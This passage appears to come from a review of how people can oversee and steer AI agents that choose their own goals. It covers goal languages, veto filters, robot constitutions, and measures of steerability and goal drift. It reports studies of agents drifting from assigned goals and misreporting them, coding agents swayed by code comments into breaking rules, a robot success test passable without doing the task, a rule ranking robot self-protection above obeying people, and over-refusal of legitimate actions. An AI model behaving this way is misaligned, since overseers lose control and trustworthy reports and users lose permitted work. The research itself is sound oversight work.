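XLand's goals depend only on the current situation, so they can't require one thing to happen before another. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, developed a formal language that can express goals with this kind of ordering. They asked people to explore a simulated child's bedroom and invent a single-player game, then translated 98 of the games into programs by hand. Each program specifies what the player should do and how to score it, and may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. One game gives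 a point for throwing a ball against a wall and then catching or touching it.

An interpreter can run these programs on a record of someone's play and calculate the score. Before an agent pursued a goal, an overseer could automatically search it for anything on a banned list, such as throwing the laptop. The overseer could also run the goal on recordings of people breaking things, to see whether it would reward them. Davidson and colleagues had 382 recordings of play, but used them for other purposes, such as estimating whether a game was feasible.

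The language allows infinitely many programs. To generate new ones, Davidson and colleagues trained a scoring function to score the human games higher than randomly damaged copies. They then ran an evolutionary search that kept the best game it found for each of 2,000 combinations of features. The human games covered only 47 of these combinations.

One hundred people rated a selection of games without knowing where they came from. They rated generated games about the same as human-made ones if a human-made game had the same combination of features. They found the other generated games harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. These other games made up about 98% of the 2,000 generated. A goal in a formal language can therefore be easy for a program to check but hard for a person to follow.

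The instructions for one of these games are to throw golf balls so that they stop in a bin, but the scoring rule subtracts four points for every ball that does. An agent trained on the score would learn to keep the balls out of the bin, while someone who had read only the instructions would expect it to throw them in.

A small language also excludes some reasonable goals. Davidson and colleagues left out six games that were unclear and two that were too complex, and they note that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. They didn't train an agent to play the games, so the study doesn't show what range of skills an agent would learn from them.

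### Goals in general-purpose code

A language model can instead write goals in an ordinary programming language, which removes most of the limits on what the goals can describe. In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote each goal as code for a reward function, guided by estimates of difficulty and learnability. A single agent then practised these goals, sampled according to its learning progress. In preliminary experiments, more of the goals were learnable than with an adapted version of *OMNI-EPIC*.

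In *OMNI-EPIC*, a language model describes a task in English, then writes Python code for the simulated world, the reward and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it. Another model discards tasks it classifies as uninteresting. A simulated robot that can only drive, turn and jump then trains on each remaining task for about an hour.

In one run the robot learned 16 tasks, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and failed to learn 6. In a longer run of 200 rounds, the system proposed tasks ranging from kicking a ball into a goal to clearing a construction site. The robot wasn't trained in this run, so the variety of tasks doesn't show that it had equally varied skills.

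A success test written in code is exact, but it may not match the task's description. In one published task, the robot is supposed to push a cube into a target zone. A variable in the success test is named as if it held the cube's distance from the zone, but the code measures the robot's distance instead. The robot could therefore pass by driving into the zone and leaving the cube behind. Another task requires the robot to climb onto a box and jump on top of a wall, but it passes if any part of it touches the wall.

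Fifty people judged whether videos of the robot matched the task descriptions, and their judgments agreed with the results of the success tests 72.7% of the time. Some disagreements may have been the viewers' mistakes, but the two examples show that the code was sometimes wrong. Such errors would be hard to detect automatically, because no program can determine in general what another program will do.

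A model can violate written limits on its goals. The prompt for the construction-site task states that the robot can't pick up or carry objects, and prohibits suggesting tasks that require this. The model still proposed that the robot pick up 15 pieces of debris and put each in the correct bin. A grammar without the verb "pick up" could not have produced that goal.

According to the description, the robot must also avoid hitting the vehicles on the site. In the code, each moment of contact with a vehicle subtracts 1 point, finishing the job adds 100, and collisions don't affect the success test. The prompt includes a requirement that tasks do no harm to people, but no later step checks for harm.

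Limiting the code to a familiar setting might make it easier to review. Dreaming in Code, a system by Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), uses models to write variations of a single game, Craftax. An overseer who knew Craftax wouldn't have to learn a completely new world for every task, but would still have to read the code.

### Goals in free text

Voyager and LMA3 (Colas and colleagues' kitchen agent) both wrote their goals as ordinary sentences. A program can search such a goal for particular words, but a filter that blocks "delete" would miss "make some room on the disk", so a person or another model has to judge what the goal would lead the agent to do. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* writes its goal after reading the user's input but before starting any task, which would be a convenient time for someone to review it.

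Goals in ordinary language don't have to be open-ended. The text world that Gaven and colleagues used had 25,000 goals, which one person could review in about 417 hours at a minute each.

| System | Goal space | Reported breadth | What an overseer can check before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGINE | 256 achievable goals and some impossible ones | 76% average success on goals never described to it | Every goal, but not the learned achievement test |
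| XLand | More than 10¹⁸ goals | Some reward in every test task a person could solve | Every condition, and by program any goal |
| Davidson and colleagues | Infinitely many programs | 2,000 games generated, none learned by an agent | By program, what a goal mentions and which recorded behaviour it rewards |
| *OMNI-EPIC* | Almost any task its simulator can run | 16 tasks learned in one run | Whether the code runs, but only by judgement whether it fits the description |
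| LMA3 | Practically unlimited | About 9,000 goal descriptions collected | Only by judgement |

The breadth figures can't show how many skills an agent loses by having a fixed grammar, because the systems worked in different worlds and counted different things. The evidence about oversight is also indirect. These papers mostly measure learning and variety, and none tests how often people notice a bad goal. Davidson and colleagues' ratings of how easy the games were to understand come closest. The designs show which checks are possible, but we can only infer whether those checks would make an agent safer.

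### Middle courses

One compromise is a grammar that grows when a person approves a new word. IMAGINE could not form any goals about flowers because its caregiver never used the word "flower". Approving that word would have added eight goals, such as "grow blue flower". In the example with 120 goals, a new object adds 12 goals and a new verb adds 40. Verbs need more careful review because a verb such as "burn" would apply to every object already on the list.

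The list of goals may eventually become too long to reread. Ten verbs, 10 colours and 100 objects would give 10,000 goals, which would take about 167 hours to review at one minute each. The overseer would then be approving individual words and trusting that their combinations were safe.

A person could also review the program that generates the goals. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model writes a reusable function that produces goals, then adjusts the function's parameters. Reviewing the function once and setting limits on its parameters would be much less work than reading every goal, provided the model couldn't rewrite the function afterwards.

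Designers can also restrict what the code can use. *InterEvolve* (2026), a system for humanoid robots that move objects, divides each reward program into parts that can be edited separately, such as target heights and the conditions for finishing a stage. The program's expressions can read only a declared interface. A similar restriction could prevent a reward from using people's locations. The reward then couldn't encourage the robot to approach anyone, but it also couldn't penalise the robot for bumping into someone.

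An agent could also propose goals in free text and have a language model translate them into a small formal language for checking. Davidson and colleagues did this translation by hand and suggest that language models could take it over. But the translation could leave something out. For example, "Tidy the desk without waking the baby" might become a program that checks only where the pens and papers are, so an agent trained on it would have no reason to be quiet.

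The overseer should therefore approve the program that will supply the reward, as well as the original sentence. To find missing conditions, they could run the program on two recordings of someone tidying the desk, one quiet and one noisy. If both got the same score, the translation would have left out the condition about the baby.

Some goals won't translate, and a human overseer would have to review those directly. If 90 of an agent's 100 daily proposals translated and passed the checks, the overseer would have only ten to read. But those ten would probably include the vaguest and most unusual goals, which are the hardest to judge.

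## Trials in which people add, veto or reweight goals

Reading an agent's proposals helps only if the reader can change what the agent does next. In a mixed-initiative system, both a person and an agent can suggest what to do, so the system needs a rule for who proposes goals and who decides which ones the agent pursues. In Voyager, GPT-4 normally did both. Other projects have let people propose or choose some of the goals, though in some of these projects a program stood in for the person. Most of these projects measured how much the agent learned, and few measured whether it became safer.

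### Suggesting goals just out of reach

In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) tested goal injection with a simulated robot arm and five blocks. Each goal was an arrangement of the blocks, described by 30 yes-or-no values that recorded, for each of the ten pairs, whether the two blocks were close together and whether either was above the other. About 70,000 arrangements were physically possible. On its own, the agent could only choose goals from arrangements it had already encountered, and it never discovered stacks of four or five blocks.

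A program acting as a teacher made the suggestions. It had a map of the possible arrangements, with links between those that were one block move apart, and a list of those the agent had found so far. The teacher first suggested an arrangement the agent had found that was one move away from one it had not. If the agent succeeded, the teacher suggested the new arrangement. If the agent then failed, it stored the pair and could practise it later without the teacher.

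The agent mastered every kind of arrangement in the tests with suggestions in only 0.2% of episodes. Agents that received suggestions in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than one that received them in every episode, so sharing control of the curriculum worked better than leaving it entirely to the teacher. Choosing goals by learning progress helped less. An agent can measure its progress only on goals it already knows, whereas the teacher could point to new ones.

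The teacher also helped the agent reproduce arrangements it had found by itself, such as two separate stacks of two. The agent couldn't do this reliably until the teacher started suggesting the step before them.

These learning gains may be larger than a real person could achieve, because a human teacher wouldn't have a complete map of the goals or a perfect record of what the agent had discovered. The agent couldn't decline a suggestion, and no arrangement of blocks could do harm. The memory that made rare suggestions so effective could be a problem in other settings, because an agent would keep practising a bad suggestion long after the person who made it had left.

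### Suggestions that an agent can change

The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, which runs on the small language model Qwen3-4B, has more control over its goals. The user proposes a task, which the agent may refine, modify or replace. The study is qualitative and does not report how often the agent replaced a task, so it is unclear how much control users lost in practice.

When nobody gave it a task, the agent wrote common programming exercises, including a leap-year checker and several programs to detect square numbers. The researchers occasionally asked for more novel tasks, and the agent made reasonable changes in its next run. But it updated its long-term memory file only when it chose to, and it didn't save the feedback, so the effect soon disappeared. Developers could fix this by having ordinary code save all feedback, though the agent might still give it little weight.

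Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AIvilization v0*, describe a system that stores people's suggestions by design. It is a public simulation in which tens of thousands of language-model agents work, study and trade, and their users can influence them in three ways:

- A long-term goal goes into the agent's long-term memory and affects how it plans and ranks its tasks.
- An immediate command, such as buying something or going to sleep, goes to a simpler planner. The agent records the result, which may later affect its habits.
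- Conversation doesn't trigger any action directly, but it can change the agent's diary and its written profile, which covers things like its values and personality.

Separate channels let a user tell the agent to "eat something" without changing its goal. They also make some effects hard to foresee, because a casual remark could alter the profile and so influence later goals.

Fan and colleagues looked for such effects in the records of 13,173 agents. They measured the distance between each profile and the agent's next one, from 0 for identical text to 1 for no overlap. The average distance was about 0.76, so the wording changed a great deal anyway. The distance was 0.003 greater in periods when a user sent at least one message, and 0.0084 greater, or about 1% of the usual change, when a user sent eight or more. Of the three channels, only long-term goals had an effect that remained statistically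 significant after correction for multiple tests.

The messages came from real people, which is a strength, but they were not randomly assigned, and users may write more when a lot is happening to their agent. The comparison also measures how much a profile changed, not whether it changed as the user wanted. If a user told an agent to study harder and it became more rebellious, that would count as an effect.

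Even when an agent accepts a goal, the person may not know what steps it will take. In a separate experiment without outside users, Fan and colleagues told 80 agents to make computer chips as efficiently as possible. A simulator checked each plan against the rules of the world and repaired it. It changed every plan and kept about 40% of the original actions on average. Most of the additions in these experiments were practical, such as moving to the right place or resting, but a person's approval of the first plan would not have covered the one the agent used.

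### Rules that filter a robot's proposals

Vetoes matter more for agents that can cause physical damage. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) let 53 robots propose their own tasks in four office buildings over seven months, with just over 20 running at once at peak. The study collected about 77,000 attempts.

A robot drove up to some objects, and one model described the scene. A language model then proposed tasks, such as putting a pear into a cup. Another call to a language model checked each proposal against written rules, which Ahn and colleagues called a robot constitution. It either rejected the task or assigned it to a suitable method: a scripted program that could only pick things up, a learned policy called RT-2, or a person operating the robot by remote control. The robot attempted one accepted task, chosen at random.

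The rules banned tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects, electrical equipment or anything heavier than a book. They also included a version of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, with two swapped so that protecting the robot came before obeying people, because Ahn and colleagues worried that people would ask for things that damaged the robots. This order would be dangerous in a robot that could resist being switched off. Here, it only guided which tasks the language model proposed and accepted, and every robot had a physical stop button.

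In a sample of 259 proposals, 31 (12%) were unsafe or beyond the robot's abilities. The filter caught 17 of them and missed 14. It also rejected 28 suitable tasks, so most of its rejections were mistakes. Those mistakes did little harm, because a robot needs only one acceptable task at a time. The 14 misses matter more. They were all tasks for remote control, where the prompt asked for complex and creative proposals, and the human operators rejected every one.

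People therefore made up for the filter's failures in this sample, but only because they checked each remote-control task before starting it. Such tasks made up about 4% of all attempts. For the rest, one person usually supervised three to five robots. Staff had also already removed unsafe objects from the buildings, so the filter would probably have received more dangerous proposals in an ordinary office.

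Ahn and colleagues tested the filter under harder conditions by setting up five scenes with people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals. They also varied the prompt that generated the tasks. The last row of the table gives the ordinary sample for comparison.

| How the tasks were generated | Unsuitable proposals | Share of these that the filter caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that encouraged unsafe tasks | 36 of 49 | 94% |
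| Prompt without the rules | 41 of 50 | 85% |
| Prompt with the rules | 15 of 50 | 67% |
| Prompt with the rules, ordinary scenes | 31 of 259 | 55% |

The rules clearly helped at both stages. Without them, the filter caught only 11% of the unsuitable proposals in the first row. The filter did best on the worst proposals, which came from the prompt for unsafe tasks. That prompt included examples that are easy to recognise, such as poking a person with a pen. Once the generator was given the rules too, the unsuitable tasks that remained were probably less obvious. The filter stopped ten of the 15 in the third row, whereas it would have stopped 14 if it had still caught 94%. A developer who tests a filter only on blatantly dangerous goals will therefore overestimate how well it works on an agent that has been given safety rules.

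### Constitutions written by a model

Ahn and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, and a short list can't cover every hazard. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had a model write them instead. The model generated a hazard for a picture of a home or office, such as a chainsaw on a table, and wrote rules to prevent harm. A model could then amend the rules over repeated rounds, generating a case where a rule gave the wrong answer and revising that rule. For example, a ban on injuring people would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended version required the robot to minimise harm.

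In one test of the constitutions, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged instructions for robots and people, and its answers were compared with human judgments. In a second test, the model was prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow any constitution it had.

| Constitution | Agreement with people, normal prompt | Agreement, adversarial prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
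| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues' main result is the 84.3% in the last row, but most of the improvement came from the adversarial test. With the normal prompt, the longest constitution raised agreement by only 4.1 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from the wording of the question, since the model without a constitution classified instructions by whether they were undesirable, while the others classified them by whether they broke a rule. One constitution with two rules reached 88.8% with the normal prompt but fell to 61.3% with the adversarial one. Detailed rules seem most useful as protection when a model's own judgment fails.

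Detail also makes the rules harder for people to check. The longest constitution has about 298,000 characters and would take more than four hours to read at 1,200 characters a minute. The version with 32 rules did nearly as well and would take about ten minutes. Sermanet and colleagues recommend that people review and edit a constitution before using it, which is much more realistic with the shorter one.

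More rules can also lead to silly vetoes. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. In all these tests, the model was judging people's instructions, so the results don't show how well the constitutions would filter a robot's own goals.

Later work from Google DeepMind treats this kind of judgment as one of several layers of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a robot system that reasons about safety before acting and has low-level safeguards such as collision avoidance. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces a newer set of tests, ASIMOV-2.0, and reports several weaknesses in leading models. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, the models did better at understanding danger from text than from video, and none reasoned adequately about a particular robot's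 physical limits. Models small enough to run on the robot also did worse than large ones. These weaknesses would all matter for a filter that must quickly judge a proposed goal from camera images.

*ARC* also argues that passing such tests doesn't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. A constitution can include a rule about being careful with plants, but it can't cover someone's wish to have the greenhouse left alone this week, so a person would still have to supply that veto.

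### Making some goals more common

A person could also reweight AutoRT's goals by adding a general instruction to its prompt, such as "collect gardening tasks". Across five scenes, 61% of the proposals were relevant with such guidance and 28% without it. The share of tasks the robot could do fell slightly, from 83% to 77%. Since about four in ten proposals were still irrelevant even with guidance, someone who needed to rule out other tasks would have to use a veto.

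Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, gave people a finer control. Their method, Human Guided Exploration, is for an agent that has a difficult final goal and must decide which intermediate states to practise reaching. People look at two states the agent has visited and say which is closer to the final goal. A network learns from these answers to estimate the distance d from any state to the goal, and the agent picks a state to return to and explore from with a probability proportional to

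exp(−αd).

The number α sets how much the agent relies on the estimates. Suppose two states have estimated distances of 1 and 3. If α is 1, the agent picks the closer one 88% of the time. If α is 0.5, it does so 73% of the time. If α is 0, it ignores people's answers and picks each state equally often.

Torne and colleagues tried this with 109 people in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 answers about a robot in a simulated kitchen. Most of the people had no special expertise. They took less than two minutes on average to give 30 answers, so the experiment required about three hours of human effort. The agent learned better from their answers than from ones generated by a simple program. Two experiments with a real robot needed fewer answers, but the robot had also learned from five demonstrations beforehand. It needed about 130 answers over 20 hours to learn to pick up and place an object, and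 150 over six hours to learn to draw. The comparisons with rival methods on six simulated tasks used artificial feedback, so they are weaker evidence about what people can do.

The method copes well with people's mistakes because their answers affect only where the agent explores. The agent learns how to act by hindsight relabelling, which doesn't use those answers. Wrong answers slow learning, but the agent can still learn the task eventually.

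Relabelling helps the agent learn, but it limits what people can prevent. Suppose the agent once drops a knife on the floor, and everyone says this is far from the goal. The agent will return to that state less often, but it will still use the attempt to learn how to put a knife on the floor. To remove that skill from its training, developers would also have to delete the attempt or block the relabelled goal.

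People have also steered open-ended searches by choosing the results they like. Picbreeder, a website that Secretan and colleagues described in 2008, showed visitors computer-generated pictures and bred new ones from their favourites. In 2014, Woolley and Stanley combined this kind of selection with novelty search, so that a program could search for unfamiliar descendants of the candidates a person had picked. In both cases, the person decides which of the program's candidates to breed from. This suits pictures because a person can judge them at a glance and a poor choice does no harm.

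### Who decides, and how much they have to read

These trials divided the two roles in different ways. They also differed in whether real people took part and in what they measured.

| Trial | Who proposes | Who decides | Who played the person's part | What the trial measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akakzia and colleagues | Agent and teacher | Whichever of them proposed the goal | A program | Learning |
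| *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* | User and agent | Agent | The researchers | Behaviour, without counts |
| Fan and colleagues | User and agent | User or agent, within the world's rules | Members of the public | Changes in profiles |
| Ahn and colleagues | Language model | Rule filter, then an operator for remote-control tasks | Trained staff | Suitability of tasks, variety and some learning |
| Torne and colleagues | Agent | A random draw weighted by people's answers | The public and a program | Learning |

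Only AutoRT tested whether intervention stopped unsuitable goals, and it relied on people to catch the proposals its filter missed. An agent that proposes far more goals would need to send only a small share of them to reviewers. Suppose it proposes 1,000 goals a day, and an automatic check sends 2% of them to a person and lets the rest proceed. At three minutes each, reviewing those 20 goals would take one hour, whereas reviewing all 1,000 would take 50 hours.

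Whether one hour is enough depends on how common bad goals are. If 1% are bad, there are ten a day, and a perfect check could escalate them all. If 12% are unsuitable, as in AutoRT's sample, there are 120 a day, and even a perfect check could send only 20 of them to the reviewer. The other 100 would go ahead. The escalation rate has to be at least as high as the rate of bad goals, and in practice a good deal higher, because the check will also escalate some harmless goals.

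The check could instead reject goals by itself, as AutoRT's filter did. At the rates in that sample, 1,000 proposals would divide as follows:

| | Rejected | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable goals | 108 | 772 |
| Unsuitable goals | 66 | 54 |

The filter's more serious errors are the 54 unsuitable goals among the 826 it allowed, so a reviewer's time is better spent on the allowed goals than on looking for suitable ones among the 174 rejections. Reading all the rejections would take nearly nine hours at three minutes each. Someone with time for 20 reviews a day could spend 15 on the allowed goals that could do the most damage and five on allowed goals picked at random. Over 30 days, the random picks would add up to 150 goals, of which about ten would be unsuitable. This wouldn't stop most of the unsuitable goals, but it would show that the filter was missing a lot of them.

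The rule also has to cover what happens when nobody answers. If an escalated goal goes ahead after an hour without a reply, a reviewer who is away for longer than that approves everything in the queue by default. Making the goal wait is safer and needn't slow the agent much, because an open-ended agent usually has other goals it can pursue in the meantime. However, the review has to come before the attempt, because a robot that is already pouring water from a kettle can't stop halfway and wait for a reply.

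## Measuring steerability and drift in chosen goals

A reviewer could also use their records to check whether an agent's goals are changing and whether people's requests have any effect. The records would need to include every goal the agent proposes, even vetoed ones, with the time, the outcome, and each request or veto. People or a program then sort the goals into kinds and calculate each kind's share over a period. These shares are the goal distribution. Some of the attempts should also be sorted by what the agent did, because its stated goal may not match its behaviour.

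### How far the goals have moved

Suppose 50% of an agent's goals in its first month involve plants, 30% animals and 20% tools. By the sixth month the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. If p is the old distribution and q the new one, the total variation distance is

½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3.

A distance of 0.3 means that 30% of the agent's choices have moved from one kind of goal to another. The distance is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two periods have no kinds of goal in common.

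The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) = 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.5 ln 2.5 ≈ 0.27 nats.

It measures the average extra surprise a new goal causes someone who still expects the old shares. A nat is the unit of surprise when the logarithm is natural.

The two measures differ most for rare goals. If goals that involve deleting files rise from 0.1% to 5% of the total, the total variation distance is 0.049, the same as if a common kind of goal had risen from 50% to 54.9%. With all other goals counted as one kind, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.148 nats for the rise in file deletion and 0.005 nats for the rise in the common goal. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is therefore better for detecting increases in rare and dangerous goals, but it becomes infinite when a kind of goal appears for the first time. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution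 with the average of the two.

Entropy, the measure of variety used in the potion game, can stay the same even when the chosen goals drift. It is 1.03 nats in both the first and the sixth month because the same three shares have only swapped places.

Random variation between small samples can also look like drift. If an agent's true shares of three goal types stayed at 50%, 30% and 20%, two samples of 20 goals would still differ by a total variation distance of about 0.17 on average. With 2,000 goals in each sample, the average distance falls to about 0.02.

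### How far a request moves them

A simple score for steerability is the change a person obtained divided by the change they requested. If someone asks an agent to increase gardening goals from 10% to 40% of its total and the share rises to 25%, the score is (25 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 0.5. A score above 1 means the agent overshot, and a negative score means it moved in the wrong direction.

As a rough real example, a general instruction raised the share of relevant proposals from 28% to 61% in Ahn and colleagues' robot experiments. If the instruction meant that every task should be relevant, the score is 33 / 72, or about 0.46.

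The score alone leaves out several things a supervisor would want to know:

- **Delay** is how many goals the agent goes through before the change takes effect. If the share of gardening goals is 12%, 18%, 25% and 25% in successive blocks of 100 goals, the agent reaches half of its eventual change in the second block. Smaller blocks would date the change more precisely, but even with 100 goals a measured share of 25% has a standard error of about 4 points.
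- **Persistence of a veto** is how long a vetoed kind of goal stays away. If 15 of 20 vetoed kinds haven't returned after 500 goals, persistence at that point is 75%. Proposals and attempts need separate counts, since an agent might keep proposing a goal that a filter keeps blocking. The earlier frequency matters too. A kind that made up one goal in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the next 500 even without a veto.
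- **Side effects** are unrequested changes in other goals. If gardening rises from 10% to 25%, everything else must shrink from 90% to 75%. Suppose the other goals were cooking (45%), cleaning (30%) and repairs (15%). Shrinking them in proportion would give 37.5%, 25% and 12.5%. If the real shares are 45%, 29% and 1%, then 11.5% of all choices are out of place, mostly because the agent has almost stopped doing repairs.

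Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, developed a similar way to separate side effects from errors in the size of the intended change. They gave language models texts to rewrite and scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each text is a point in four-dimensional space, and a request is an arrow from the original text to the one the user wants. The steering error is the distance between the requested point and the model's rewrite.

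Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.3 for formality, and a user wants the difficulty raised to 0.7 with no change in formality. The model produces a text that scores 0.6 on both. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32, which has two parts:

- Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance requested: 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
- Orthogonality is the error at right angles to the request, divided by the distance the text moved: 0.3 / 0.42 ≈ 0.71.

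The example is close to what Chang and colleagues found. On 2,048 requests, Llama 3.3 70B had a median orthogonality of 0.718, the best of the models they tested. When asked to make a text harder to read, it also tended to make the text more formal. Larger models were better calibrated but had nearly as many side effects, and telling a model not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Reinforcement learning on a simpler, two-dimensional version cut a small model's average steering error from 0.30 to 0.12, but its average orthogonality rose from 0.147 to 0.160.

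The untrained model's lower figure is partly misleading because the model returned the original text unchanged for 13% of the requests, which avoids side effects. An agent that ignored every request about its goals would also have no side effects, so a side-effect score means little without a steerability score.

### Control points

A person can also steer an agent partway through a task. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, defines steerability by what happens at control points, the moments when an agent offers a choice or asks for confirmation. It divides an agent's actions into segments that each have a control point. A person intervenes at one of these, and evaluators compare what the agent then does with a reference showing what the person intended. Response steerability is the average similarity over many interventions:

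S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)].

τ′ is the sequence of actions after the intervention and τ* is the reference.

An agent could score well by offering only trivial choices and following the user's decisions perfectly. For example, it might let someone building a website pick the colour of a button but not which pages to include. The paper therefore adds structural steerability, which compares the agent's control points with those in an expert's demonstration.

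Under these definitions, the moment between proposing a goal and pursuing it is an obvious control point for goal-setting agents. The reference is harder to provide because many different next goals might be acceptable after a person vetoes one, so evaluators would need a set of acceptable continuations instead of a single one. The paper reports no measurements of steerability and says that the field lacks principled ways for agents to identify control points.

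An agent can also fail by stopping too often. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests whether language models can judge when a workplace action should go ahead and when it should wait for review. Across 106 scenarios and 30 model set-ups, the models held 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and allowed 1.0% of those that should have waited. In one scenario, based on a real scandal, the action was to send debt notices to 12,400 people by an unlawful method, and all 30 set-ups held it. 24 of the 30 still held the action when it was a single notice with signed legal checks. The benchmark's owner decided the correct answers, and using the majority view of three other raters instead raised the rate of wrongful holds to 41.1%. A filter for proposed goals should also be tested for both kinds of error, because a filter that blocked every goal would stop all the harmful ones.

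### Drift from an assigned goal

The most thorough measurements of goal drift come from agents whose goals people assigned. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues had a language model manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. Its prompt assigned it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent could read messages and trade stocks. Every stock suited one goal or the other, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was serving.

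In one setting, the agent faced 30 steps of pressure towards the other goal, without any instruction to change its goal. It received news of competitors doing better, emails from unhappy investors and distracting technical questions. Once it had bought the wrong stocks, it also got news praising its strategy.

In another setting, the agent's lasting goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profits as a means to that end. After 2 to 64 steps, the firm's assets reached a set value, and the agent had to notice and switch back to cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues then scored the next 10 steps. They ran this setting with and without pressure, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds.

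They used two drift scores, each measured against a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal:

- **Drift through action** is the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invests in the right stocks. If the share is 80% in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2.
- **Drift through inaction** is the rise in the share of the final portfolio made up of wrong stocks that the agent should have sold.

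Changes towards the assigned goal count as zero.

All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt simply stated the goal. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6 for action, while the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. When the goal was to cut emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A more forceful prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated this drift.

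The forceful prompt was not enough to prevent drift when agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of history. But after 64 steps and under pressure, its score for drift through inaction was 0.72 because it kept stocks it should have sold.

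Arike and colleagues also asked each agent at the end what goal it was following. The answers generally matched the drift scores, which the researchers took as a sign that self-reports reflect behaviour. Sonnet was an exception because it never stated a wrong goal in the 240 runs, so an overseer relying on its self-reports would not have known about the stocks it had failed to sell.

Further experiments suggested that agents drifted mainly because they imitated their past behaviour. Replacing the profit-seeking history with meaningless text of equal length greatly reduced drift in most cases. Clearing the history but keeping the portfolio stopped longer profit-seeking phases from causing more drift. The same imitation could affect a goal-setting agent whose context fills up with its own earlier goals.

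### Newer models and coding agents

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With an explicit prompt, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction or failed to recover fully. Some put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, which is again drift through inaction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments. In a second task, prioritizing patients in an emergency room, most models recovered much better.

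Their score describes the portfolio at one moment instead of adding up past purchases:

0.5 − 0.5 × (right stocks − wrong stocks) / total budget.

An agent with 60% of its budget in the right stocks and 40% in the wrong ones scores 0.4. If it later replaces all the wrong stocks with right ones, its score returns to zero. A cumulative score would still include the earlier mistakes, so the newer score is better for checking whether a correction has worked.

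Menon and colleagues also, in effect, tested steerability. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they changed the goal in its system prompt to cutting emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although Sonnet usually did when it could reason first. An agent that keeps its old goal in this test would look stable in a drift test, so evaluators need both tests.

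*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) measured drift as the share of steps in which a coding agent broke a rule in its prompt. Each run had 12 programming tasks, and comments in the code sometimes argued against the rule. When the rule was to pass on user records without anonymising them, GPT-5 mini always complied until comments argued for privacy, then broke the rule almost every time. When the rule was to anonymise the records, comments arguing the other way had almost no effect. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, was more easily moved away from privacy.

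Many people would prefer GPT-5 mini's choice here, but anyone able to add comments to the code could exploit the same weakness. This kind of experiment also needs a baseline, because some agents broke a rule even without contrary comments. A second model looked for deliberate violations in those cases and found none, so the agents may have broken the rule by mistake.

A single drift score doesn't show what caused the drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates commitment drift, in which the goal disappears from the agent's later contexts, from binding drift, in which the goal remains but the agent loses track of what it refers to. For example, an agent told to water the seedlings in the north bed might forget about watering (commitment drift) or water the south bed instead (binding drift). Repeating the goal in each context could fix commitment drift but might not fix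 binding drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" to mean that a temporary subgoal takes over from the main one, as when an agent keeps searching for information it already has.

### The forking test

An agent's goals may change because of its design or because of chance events. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a way to tell these causes apart, inspired by experiments on evolution. Researchers run an open-ended system for a fixed time, copy it, and continue the copies separately with different random seeds. All the copies share the same history up to the fork, so any later differences come from chance events and their effects.

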